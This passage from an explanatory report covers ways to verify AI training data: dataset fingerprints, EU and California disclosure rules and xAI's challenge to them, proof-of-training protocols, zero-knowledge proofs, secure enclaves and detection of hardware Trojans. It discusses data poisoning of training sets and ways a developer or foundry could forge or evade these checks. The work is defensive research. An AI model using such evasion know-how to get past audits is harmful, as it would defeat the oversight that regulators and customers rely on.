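This is because every item in the combined collection is equally likely to produce the smallest value, and the two fingerprints agree when that item is in both datasets. The share of matching values therefore estimates J. With 400 values, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, so the estimate will usually be within five points of the truth, the margin Trail of Bits gives. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the tool compared a training set with half of itself and estimated the overlap at 52.5%, when the true overlap was 50%.

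Datasig would be useful for checking whether two models share a contaminated dataset, but it's a poor way to detect poisoning. If an attacker replaces 0.01% of the images, as in the $60 attack, J is about 99.98%. The chance that all 400 values still match, making the two fingerprints identical, is then 0.9998^400, or 92%. Trail of Bits calls Datasig a prototype, and developers using it would still need ordinary hashes to protect against tampering.

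### What the law asks developers to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. The developer first identifies the model and gives the approximate amount of each type of data. For text, the template offers three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The upper end of the middle range is 10,000 times its lower end.

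The developer then describes the sources, including public datasets, private datasets, web crawls, users' data and material generated by other AI models. It must name the large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from them. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers can give much less detail about privately licensed data. The template ends with questions about how the developer respected website owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

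Developers don't have to include hashes, so a summary can name a public dataset without showing exactly which files the developer used. The owner of a small website outside the top 10% won't find their site on the list. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. From 2 August 2026, under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But according to the Act's preamble, the Commission's AI Office should monitor compliance without checking the training data work by work.

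California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The topics include who supplied or owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, how it cleaned them, and whether they include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The law applies to systems released since January 2022.

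These summaries give outsiders leads. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok was trained on one of her drawings. She might learn the name of a dataset and when xAI collected it. She would then have to search the dataset herself, if it is public, because the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

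OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures under the law, according to *When Courts Become the Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic had described its training data in general terms before the law took effect. Its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 listed public web pages, private data from other companies, work by paid contractors, data from users who had agreed, and material that Anthropic had generated itself. The report does not name the companies that supplied data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, goes much further and publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so anyone can hash the files.

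It isn't clear what happens to a Californian developer who publishes too little. Jones Walker notes that AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own, so the state would presumably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices.

Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the necessary information often doesn't exist. That is a fair point about ownership, since a web page rarely states reliably who holds the rights to all its text and images. It is less convincing as an argument against listing the pages, because the developer's own crawler can produce that list.

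### Trade secrets

xAI sued to stop AB 2013 three days before it took effect. The company says that good data give a model much of its advantage, and that it spends heavily on finding sources its competitors don't use. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act* lists what xAI wants to keep secret: the number of tokens, the types of data, how each dataset serves the model's purpose, and any sources more specific than the internet in general. xAI also claims that the forced disclosure violates its right to free speech, and that consumers care about how well a chatbot works, not what went into it.

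Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, reply that the law requires something like the list of ingredients on a food packet, which doesn't give away the recipe. Both oppose xAI's suit. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) also opposes it, and points out that much of what xAI calls its secret is personal data and copyrighted material it got from other people.

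The law doesn't define how detailed a "high-level" summary has to be. If a developer can comply by writing that it used web pages, licensed data and user conversations, the summary reveals almost nothing to competitors or the public. If the developer has to name an unusual supplier, the summary is more useful, but xAI's objection is also stronger.

Whitmer and Rashkovich support their case by citing the discovery of child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset. Researchers found it because they could examine the dataset itself. A summary that met AB 2013's requirements would probably not have revealed it, so the example is a better argument for giving researchers access to datasets than for publishing summaries.

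The objection also applies only to publishing the records. A developer can keep complete signed records private, publish a cryptographic commitment to them so that it can't rewrite them later, and show them to an auditor who has agreed to keep them secret.

So far the courts have let California's law stand. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and Popular AI reports that the appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

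The free-speech argument could have wider effects than the trade-secrets argument. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants the court to apply its strictest test, under which few disclosure requirements would survive. California wants the most lenient one, and Bernal chose a test in between. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger laws that require developers to report on safety as well as data.

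### The history of a copy

A complete list of hashes would not show how a developer obtained its training data, which has been the most expensive question about such data so far. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for using their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on the books was fair use, and therefore lawful without the authors' permission. He reached the same conclusion about Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, and he did not accept fair use as a defense for building a permanent collection from them. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

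If one developer buys an e-book from its publisher and another downloads an identical file from a pirate library, both files have the same hash, and the two developers' manifests will contain the same entry. The hash identifies the text in the file but not its source, so an auditor who wants to know how a developer got it needs an invoice, a licence or a download log.

The invoice might not be enough either. Anthropic began downloading pirated books in 2021 and started buying printed ones in bulk in 2024. Alsup wrote that buying a book would not excuse stealing it earlier, though it might reduce the damages. A record based on the 2024 purchase could therefore be accurate and still omit the pirated copy that led to the lawsuit. Anthropic also kept pirated books that it decided not to use for training, and a record of training data would not list them.

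## The case for proving the training run

A developer can sign a list of files and a set of weights, but the signatures don't show that the files produced the weights. Some researchers therefore treat a data record as a claim that needs evidence from the training run itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) argue in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that auditors could examine a model more effectively if they knew its training data, but that a developer can lie when reporting it. They intend such evidence for customers and regulators, and also for governments that don't believe each other's claims about military AI.

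*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) gives the example of an education board that is considering an AI tutor but has doubts about its training data. At the time, developers tended to make general claims that nobody could verify, especially about the later stages of training. The summaries that Europe and California now require are more detailed, but they still don't connect the data to the model's weights.

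### From proof of learning to proof of training data

The idea began partly as a way to settle who owns a model. A thief can copy a model's weights but not the history of how they developed. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep that history: the intermediate weights, a list of the data behind each one, signatures of those data, and the training settings. A verifier can then repeat some of the steps and see whether they lead from one set of weights to the next. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a compact condition for a valid log. For every step i,

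d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε.

Here θᵢ stands for the weights before the step, xᵢ for the data, g for the training rule, and d for the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε is the largest distance the verifier will accept.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applied the idea of training-run logs to data. It proposed a public trust for training data, which would need to check that a developer hadn't trained on a private collection before training on the trust's. A log that starts from random weights and accounts for every later change rules out an undisclosed stage of training. Unlike a list of files, it could therefore support a developer's claim to have trained only on the data it disclosed.

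A proof of learning only has to stop cheats who use less computing power than the original training did. That makes sense for theft, because a thief who could afford the full cost could train their own model. But a developer with something to hide has already paid for a full run and may be willing to pay for another to cover it up. Choi and colleagues therefore defined a stricter standard, a proof of training data, which has to work against any computationally feasible method of cheating.

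Suppose a developer (the prover) trains on an ordered dataset D* with settings M*. The run produces the final weights W* and a witness J*, which is evidence about the run, such as the intermediate weights. The verifier applies a test V, which gives 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The protocol is valid if

Pr[V(D*, M*, J*, W*) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ₁

and if, for every false account (D, M, J) with D ≠ D* that a cheat could feasibly construct,

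Pr[V(D, M, J, W*) = 0] ≥ 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. A small δ₁ means that honest developers nearly always pass, and a small δ₂ means that liars nearly always fail.

Taken literally, the second condition covers even a lie about a single document. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not meet this standard. A verifier who spends much less than the developer will almost certainly miss a few changed documents, so the paper concentrates on lies about a substantial share of the data. The researchers describe their methods as a toolkit of heuristics, not a provable guarantee.

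### How the protocol works

The protocol has six steps:

1. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes to a random number r, and hashes the result to get a seed: s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ r), where ∘ means joining end to end.
2. Publicly known programs turn the seed into the model's initial weights and the order of the documents. The developer holds back the last documents in that order and never trains on them.
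3. The developer trains the model and saves its weights at regular intervals. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the training between two checkpoints is a segment.
4. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and all the checkpoints.
5. The verifier recalculates the seed, the initial weights and the order, then runs cheap statistical tests on every segment.
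6. The verifier retrains the segments that look suspicious, along with some random ones, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

The seed makes it hard to invent a convincing training history afterwards. Changing one letter of one document changes the seed, and with it the initial weights and the order of all the documents. Without this rule, a developer could start from weights it had already trained on secret data and call them random. It could also write documents designed to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it would know what the weights would be when training reached those documents.

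Developers of large models already save checkpoints, so the protocol adds little to their work. If data arrive in instalments, developers can calculate a new seed for each one. But the protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts, because nobody knows the training data in advance. That is a large gap, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training.

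### Testing what the model has memorised

The cheap tests use a pattern that Choi and colleagues believe nobody had documented before. Just after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document slightly better than similar documents it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. The verifier measures it with the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts a text badly. For a document d and weights W, the memorisation score is

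M(d, W) = average loss on the held-out documents − loss on d.

Suppose that before a segment, the average loss on the held-out documents and the loss on a document from the segment are both 3.21, so the score is 0. After the segment, the average is 3.20 and the document's loss is 3.05, so the score is 0.15. A rise like this suggests that the model trained on the document during the segment.

One document proves little, so the verifier samples many. If the developer has lied about the order, documents from the claimed segment should be no different from the rest of the training data, and about half should have a rise larger than the median. If 65 out of 100 do, the claimed order is probably right, because chance alone would produce 65 or more only about 0.2% of the time.

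The verifier can also estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. It first finds the threshold that the rises of 10% of held-out documents fall below. Suppose that only 1% of the documents the model trained on have rises below that threshold. If the developer skipped half the documents in a segment, the skipped half will have rises like those of held-out documents, so the share of the segment below the threshold will be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. Dividing by 10% gives 0.55, which is an upper limit on the skipped share and close to the true value of 0.5.

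Choi and colleagues sample 1% of the documents in each segment. The tests need four loss calculations for each sampled document: two for the document itself, at the checkpoints before and after the segment, and one each for a held-out document and a random document from elsewhere in the training data. A loss calculation takes about a third as much computing as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the computing used for training.

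### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (weights). Choi and colleagues trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. EleutherAI, the research group that released Pythia, had published the exact order of the models' training data.

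On average, memorisation of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The pattern was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for using the tests on current models, but it seemed to weaken near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. In GPT-2, the test for skipped data distinguished complete segments from ones in which the researchers had left out as little as 5% of the documents. The tests also detected transcripts that joined two separate runs or contained made-up checkpoints.

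Memorisation tests can't find extra data, because the verifier has no copy of the secret documents to test. Researchers added 50% more web text to one segment of a GPT-2 run and, in another experiment, 5% more data as computer code. The memorisation scores looked normal both times. But the weights had moved unusually far during the altered segment, and when the researchers retrained it on the declared data, they got noticeably different weights. If a developer spreads the extra data over the whole run, no segment will stand out, so the verifier also has to retrain randomly chosen segments.

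### How many segments to retrain

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has lied about 10 of them. If the verifier retrains 50 at random, it uses 5% of the original computing power and has about a 40% chance of picking at least one false segment. Raising the chance to 95% would mean retraining about 260 segments, or 26% of the run. If the developer lied about 100 segments, retraining 50 would almost certainly catch at least one.

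A test that takes little compute can improve these odds even if it is unreliable. A test that flags each false segment 30% of the time and each honest one 2% of the time would have a 97% chance of flagging at least one of the 10 false segments, if the results are independent. It would also flag about 20 honest segments, so the verifier would have to retrain about 23 in total. That is less than half the work of the random sample, with a much better chance of catching a false segment.

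But 2.3% of a very large training run is still a lot of computing, and the verifier needs suitable hardware to do it. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead retrain a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would test those checkpoints, then request the same for a smaller segment, repeating this until the segment was small enough for the verifier to retrain.

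The verifier also sees the data, the code and the weights, and the developer has to trust it to keep them secret. A company like xAI, which went to court to avoid publishing a summary, would probably object. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would hand over only hashes beforehand, then load the actual files inside the cluster.

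### Why identical training gives different weights

If the verifier retrains an honest segment on different hardware, the weights usually won't match exactly. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it gets 1.004, rounds it to 1.00, then repeats this with the second 0.004 and ends at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

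Graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI accelerator, split each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU types split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, data order and random seed. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but runs on different types diverged.

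The simplest remedy is to tolerate small differences between the verifier's result and the developer's. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the results are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. A strict limit would fail honest developers, but a loose one would make cheating possible, and other researchers have exploited the tolerance to forge proofs of learning.

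Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences instead. The developer calculates with more digits than the final model needs and rounds after each operation, which erases most of the differences. Rounding fails when a result is close to a boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. The auditor ignores the log when both results are near the same whole number, such as 2.9999 and 3.0001, because ordinary rounding already gives 3 for both.

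If honest runs produce identical weights, the two sides can locate a disagreement by comparing hashes of their checkpoints. They start with the checkpoint in the middle of the run. If the hashes match, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise it lies in the first. They keep halving in this way, and in a run with 1,000 checkpoints they need about ten comparisons to find the first segment on which they disagree. A judge can then rerun that segment alone to find out who is wrong. If several auditors check the run, only one of them has to be honest for the client to learn of a false result.

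The method produced exact matches between all three GPU types, both when the researchers trained an image model with 23 million parameters from scratch and when they fine-tuned GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. Storage would be a bigger problem for large models. The compressed log for GPT-2 took about 18 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. If its size grows in proportion to the amount of text, a log for the 8.8 billion tokens that Choi and colleagues used would fill roughly 300 terabytes. The auditor had to correct only about 20 values per step, so nearly all of that log would be unnecessary, but nobody can yet predict which values will need correcting. The researchers have also not adapted the method to training spread over many machines, which is how developers train all large models.

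### Proving the arithmetic without showing the data

A verifier who checks a training run by repeating it must be allowed to see everything. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by letting the developer convince the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer commits to its data and weights, then expresses each training step as a set of equations. Checking every equation would take as long as training, so the verifier combines them into a polynomial and tests it at a random point.

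Straight lines illustrate why checking one random point can be enough to catch a false result. Two different lines cross at most once, so if a verifier compares a false line with the true one at a point picked at random from a million, the false line passes at most one time in a million. Real proofs use more complicated curves, but the verifier picks from so many points that a false result has almost no chance of passing. Some functions in a language model don't reduce to simple arithmetic, so the prover shows that their values appear in a published table.

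Proving a whole training run this way is still very slow. When Sun, Bai and colleagues presented their method in *zkDL* (2023), they knew of no earlier proof of deep-learning training that worked for networks with millions of parameters. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), their method took tens of seconds for a network with 10 million parameters. In a later system, Kaizen, each proof also confirms the previous one, so the final proof stays small however long the training lasts. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) reports that Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove each training step on an image model called VGG-11. Srivastava and colleagues give a figure of 22 minutes for a simplified version of VGG-11 with 10 million parameters and a batch of 16 images. Their own method trained and audited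 a comparable step in six seconds.

Proofs of fine-tuning have reached larger models by covering less of the training. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, but a typical add-on for it has about 65,000. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single LoRA steps on models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters. Each proof took two to four minutes on one Nvidia A100, and anyone could verify it in under four seconds. Calculating the commitments took another three to nine minutes. Each step used only one text, so proving one pass through 10,000 examples at that rate would take two weeks to a month, not counting the commitments.

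*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster method, which takes about 17 seconds to prove a step of 2,048 tokens when only a small add-on to the model is trained. The final proof for a complete run is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can verify it in a fifth of a second. But at 17 seconds per step, one machine would need about 2,600 years to prove a run of 10 trillion tokens. Updating all the weights instead of an add-on would multiply the work by roughly ten, and a larger model would increase it further. Thousands of machines could share the job, but it would probably still cost far more than the training.

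In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also conclude that proving the full training of a large language model is "prohibitively expensive". They prove a test result instead. The developer commits to a finished model before an auditor picks the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. For the main operations, the proofs took 41 to 59 seconds on models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training lasted, because the proof doesn't cover the training. An auditor could test a particular document, and an unusually low loss would suggest that the model had memorised it, but the proof wouldn't show which data the developer used.

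A full proof of training would show that a stated procedure, applied to committed data from a stated starting point, produced the weights. The verifier would still have to check whether the committed data match the developer's record. A proof of fine-tuning also takes the original model as given. If a developer fine-tunes a model of unknown origin on 10,000 licensed documents, a valid proof covers those documents but not the trillions of tokens used to train the original model.

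### What ZKPROV proves

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) seems to offer a way to link a model to its training dataset without proving every training step, which would be too slow. In the paper's example, a hospital approves a dataset and a company fine-tunes a model on it. A doctor who asks the model a question should get, along with the answer, a proof that the model learned from approved data.

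The hospital signs a description of the dataset that includes a commitment to all its records. The company fine-tunes the model and calculates ΔW, the change in the weights of each layer. It also generates a list of numbers, v, from secret random values that it used to commit to the hospital's description and signature. It then multiplies each weight change by the matching number in v and adds up the results to get a binding value, B. With each answer, the company proves that:

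- the hospital signed the description;
- the company calculated v and B correctly;
- ΔW is the difference between the original and the new weights;
- the proof belongs to this question and answer.

None of these statements involves a training step. Suppose a layer has two weights, fine-tuning on the approved data changes them by 2 and −1, and v is (3, 5). Then B = 2 × 3 − 1 × 5 = 1. If the company had secretly used other data that changed the weights by 4 and 1, B would be 4 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 17. Both calculations are correct, so the company could prove either one with the same signed description.

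Namazi and colleagues say ZKPROV gives statistical guarantees that the model couldn't have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. The four statements don't seem to support that. In the formal security argument, a proof counts as forged if it relies on a description the hospital never signed. This doesn't cover a company that has a genuine signature but trained on other data. The proof also doesn't show that the model produced the answer. Namazi and colleagues suggest adding separate proofs of training and of the model's answers, but a proof of training would bring back the computation that ZKPROV was meant to avoid.

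The reported times are also hard to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 800 biomedical questions and ran the proofs on a MacBook Air. One table lists 1.45 seconds to generate a proof for 32 layers and about a second to verify it, but a comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds to generate a proof, with no explanation for the difference. The times for one, two and three datasets are identical to those for 8, 16 and 32 layers, which suggests a copying error.

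### Training inside a secure enclave

Secure enclaves replace the mathematical proof with a signature from the hardware. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs code the processor's owner can't read or alter. In attested training, a program inside the enclave hashes the data it reads, trains the model, and hashes the finished weights. The chip then signs a statement that links both hashes to the hash of the program. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the security company Mithril Security have demonstrated a tool that issues certificates linking a model's weights to its training code and data.

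A verifier who trusts the chip can read the program to see what the statement means. If the program starts from random weights and accepts only files on a published list, the statement is good evidence that the model was trained only on those files.

Older enclaves were a poor fit for this because they protected only the main processor, while training runs mostly on GPUs. *PAL*M* (2026) explains that newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and that some GPUs, starting with Nvidia's H100, can join the protected area. Developers can therefore train inside an enclave without rewriting all the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the next generation, which also encrypts the links between GPUs. A remote verifier checks reports from the processor and the GPUs, and the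 GPUs release their encryption keys only if the reports are valid.

The overhead can be small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. But those figures are for running finished models. Training could slow down more, because GPUs exchange far more data during training and large runs use many machines.

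Developers with older GPUs could combine an enclave with random checks. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an enclave on the main processor keeps the model's weights and updates them, while an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations. The enclave repeats a random selection of these calculations to catch a GPU that returns false results. The system is designed for differentially private training, which adds random noise so that no single person's data can influence the model much. A developer could use the same arrangement to record training data, though the record's reliability would depend on the random checks as well as the enclave.

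Attested training is the most practical of these methods for large models, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and root of trust. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. A developer also has to set up the enclave before training begins, so it can't get an attestation for an existing model without retraining it.

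## Can a change made in the factory be found afterwards?

An attestation from a secure enclave can be trusted only as far as the chip that signs it. Someone at a foundry could alter a company's clean layout before production. Whether to accredit makers or test their products depends largely on how likely a later inspection is to reveal the change.

Every chip is tested for faults before sale, but these tests won't settle whether it was changed in the factory. CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, which reports on a 2013 workshop of chip and software specialists, explains that manufacturers check whether a chip does what its designers intended, but not whether it does anything else. Checking for everything else would take too long. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion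 of them per second would need roughly 10^22 years. Ordinary testing would therefore almost certainly miss a Trojan triggered by only one particular pair of numbers.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

The alternative is to look at the circuit itself. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tried this on chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the silicon and the layout files. The researchers couldn't add Trojans to existing chips, so Moos edited the layout files to no longer match them, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were, the same article reports.

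Digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple job, such as reversing a signal. The team took several thousand pictures of the lowest layers with an electron microscope and lined them up with the layouts. Software then checked whether each cell looked like the type named in the layout. It examined more than 1.5 million cells and found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28 nm chip.

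The team published its pictures, and Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed them again with a new method. They report results for the 24 changes in which one standard cell replaced another:

| Process generation | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
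| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

These are good results, but six swaps per chip is a small sample. A method that catches only 61% of swaps would still find all six about one time in 20.

A team could check the false alarms for one chip, though not for hundreds. In 2023 the software wrongly flagged about one cell in 3,000. An accelerator with 80 billion transistors might have 5 billion logic cells, so the same error rate would produce about 1.7 million false alarms. At ten seconds each, one analyst would need a little over two years to check them.

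The team had to destroy its chips to photograph them. The transistors lie between a thick slab of silicon and many layers of wiring, and an electron microscope can image only what is near the surface, so technicians have to grind or etch the material away until they reach the layer they want. Dirt is also a problem, since a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

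### Cells that look alike

The poor result at 28 nm could be due to pictures that were too blurred or to different cells that really do look the same. A better microscope would help only with the blur.

Dorschel and colleagues separated the two by averaging 50 pictures of each type of cell, which removed most of the noise. They recorded the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and compared cells that have the same width but do different things. Each pair's score was the share of vias that lined up. For example, if two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

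Five pairs scored 1 in the 28 nm library, one each in the 90 and 40 nm libraries, and none in the 65 nm library. Most of these pairs are opposites. One cell passes a signal on and the other reverses it, or one outputs a 1 exactly when the other outputs a 0. Some pairs differ slightly in features other than their vias, but Dorschel and colleagues doubt that an inspector could rely on these differences. They also expect little benefit from photographing the lowest wiring layer, because opposite cells have their contacts in the same places.

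Both explanations were partly right. The new method found the three swaps that the 2023 software had missed, so the pictures contained enough information to catch them. The Bochum team had hoped that machine learning would do this, but conventional geometry was enough. However, the 2023 swaps weren't the hardest to detect, because an attacker who knows the cell library would swap cells that look identical.

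Dorschel and colleagues altered two layouts of a small open-source processor to show how much harm this could do. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as having the highest level of access. They never manufactured either version, but they had pictures of nearly all the cells involved and concluded that an inspector using such pictures would not see the change. A functional test could still expose this Trojan, because any program that tried to read forbidden data would succeed. Hiding it behind a rare trigger would take many more swaps.

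The defence adds little to the chip's size or power use. When the researchers barred the design software from using the nine cell types in the identical pairs, the 28 nm processor grew by 0.013% and used 0.022% more power. A saboteur at the foundry could still insert one of the barred cells, but it could no longer pass for an identical cell in the layout. Only the chip's designer can take this precaution, and only before production. Someone who buys accelerators off the shelf can ask whether the designer took it, but can't add it later.

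Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to be more common at smaller sizes, but this is a guess based on a single 28 nm library. Current accelerators use processes several generations newer, for which there doesn't seem to be a comparable public set of images and layouts. The experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about the chips that matter most for AI.

### Doping and analogue Trojans

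An attacker can alter a chip without swapping cells by changing how its transistors are doped. Doping means adding small amounts of other elements to the silicon to control how it conducts. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed the doping of some transistors in a design and left all the wiring in place. One of their targets was based on the random number generator in Intel's processors, which supplies secret keys. The change cut the number of values an attacker would have to try from 2^128 to 2^32, or about 4 billion, which an ordinary computer can test quickly.

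The altered generator passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness. The self-test compresses a long series of outputs into a short checksum, and a faulty circuit can occasionally produce the right checksum. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) addresses this weakness. A general remedy is to choose the test inputs after manufacture, so the attacker can't know which checksum to match.

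The change can be seen under an electron microscope, although Becker and colleagues had also expected it to escape optical inspection because all the visible shapes stay the same. In 2014 Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues stripped a chip down to its contacts and showed that differences in doping appear as differences in brightness. Dorschel and colleagues accept that this method works but expect it to be expensive and difficult across an entire chip. An inspector interested in one circuit, such as a random number generator, could photograph just that part.

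Yang, Hicks and colleagues had a chip made with a working Trojan inside for *A2* (2016). To an open-source processor, they added an analogue circuit, which responds to gradual changes in charge instead of 0s and 1s and could be as small as a single logic gate. A program that repeated an unusual operation often enough would trigger it and gain full control of the processor. None of the ordinary test programs the researchers ran triggered it. Tools that search for suspicious digital logic had little to find, because the trigger was analogue.

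Unlike altered doping, the A2 circuit adds something to the chip that isn't in the layout, so a careful comparison of pictures should reveal it if the inspector picks an altered chip. As a defence against A2, *T-TER* (2019) proposes arranging the wiring around likely targets so that tampering leaves evidence. It also cites a 2018 method for detecting A2 while the chip is running.

### A reference that the inspector can trust

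All these comparisons need a reference. An inspector can use a chip known to be good, but there may not be one if the same foundry made all the chips. The layout file is usually the better reference. The Bochum team had a reliable layout because one of its members drew it. Dorschel and colleagues likewise assume that the design was clean when it left the designer.

Checking the design before fabrication is therefore a necessary first step, and engineers have begun to use language models for it. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* applied them to the module that receives control requests in Nvidia's open accelerator design. The models listed what needed protection, proposed a threat and wrote the tests. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 requests to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an unused address.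 Another part of the system may check permissions in a finished product, so this isn't necessarily a flaw there. A weakness like this in published code is also easier to find than a Trojan that somebody has tried to hide.

*Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* warns that unreliable AI testing tools could lead to security breaches. Even a perfect check of the design would not show what the foundry did with the file afterwards.

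The foundry also has legitimate reasons to change the file. Light blurs very small shapes, so engineers distort the mask patterns to compensate. They also widen lines too narrow for their machines to print. The inspector must tell these corrections from sabotage. According to *Fab Forensics*, by Bloom, Narahari and Simha, ordinary mask inspection doesn't help, because it looks for defects such as contamination and would not detect edits to the file.

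Bloom and colleagues propose recording every edit instead. A security chip in each editing workstation would hash the changes, along with the user's login and the time, and send the designer a signed log. The foundry would then print a final hash on the chips. This could expose a rogue employee but wouldn't stop a dishonest owner. The proposal assumes that the owner is honest and that employees can't open the workstations and tamper with the hardware. The designer would still have to review a very large number of edits and recognise the malicious one.

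### Ten altered chips in 100,000

Suppose now that the reference is sound and that the laboratory never misses a change. A customer orders 100,000 accelerators, and an attacker has altered 10 of them. If the customer sends 299 random chips to the laboratory, which would usually be enough if 1% were bad, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^299 ≈ 2.9%.

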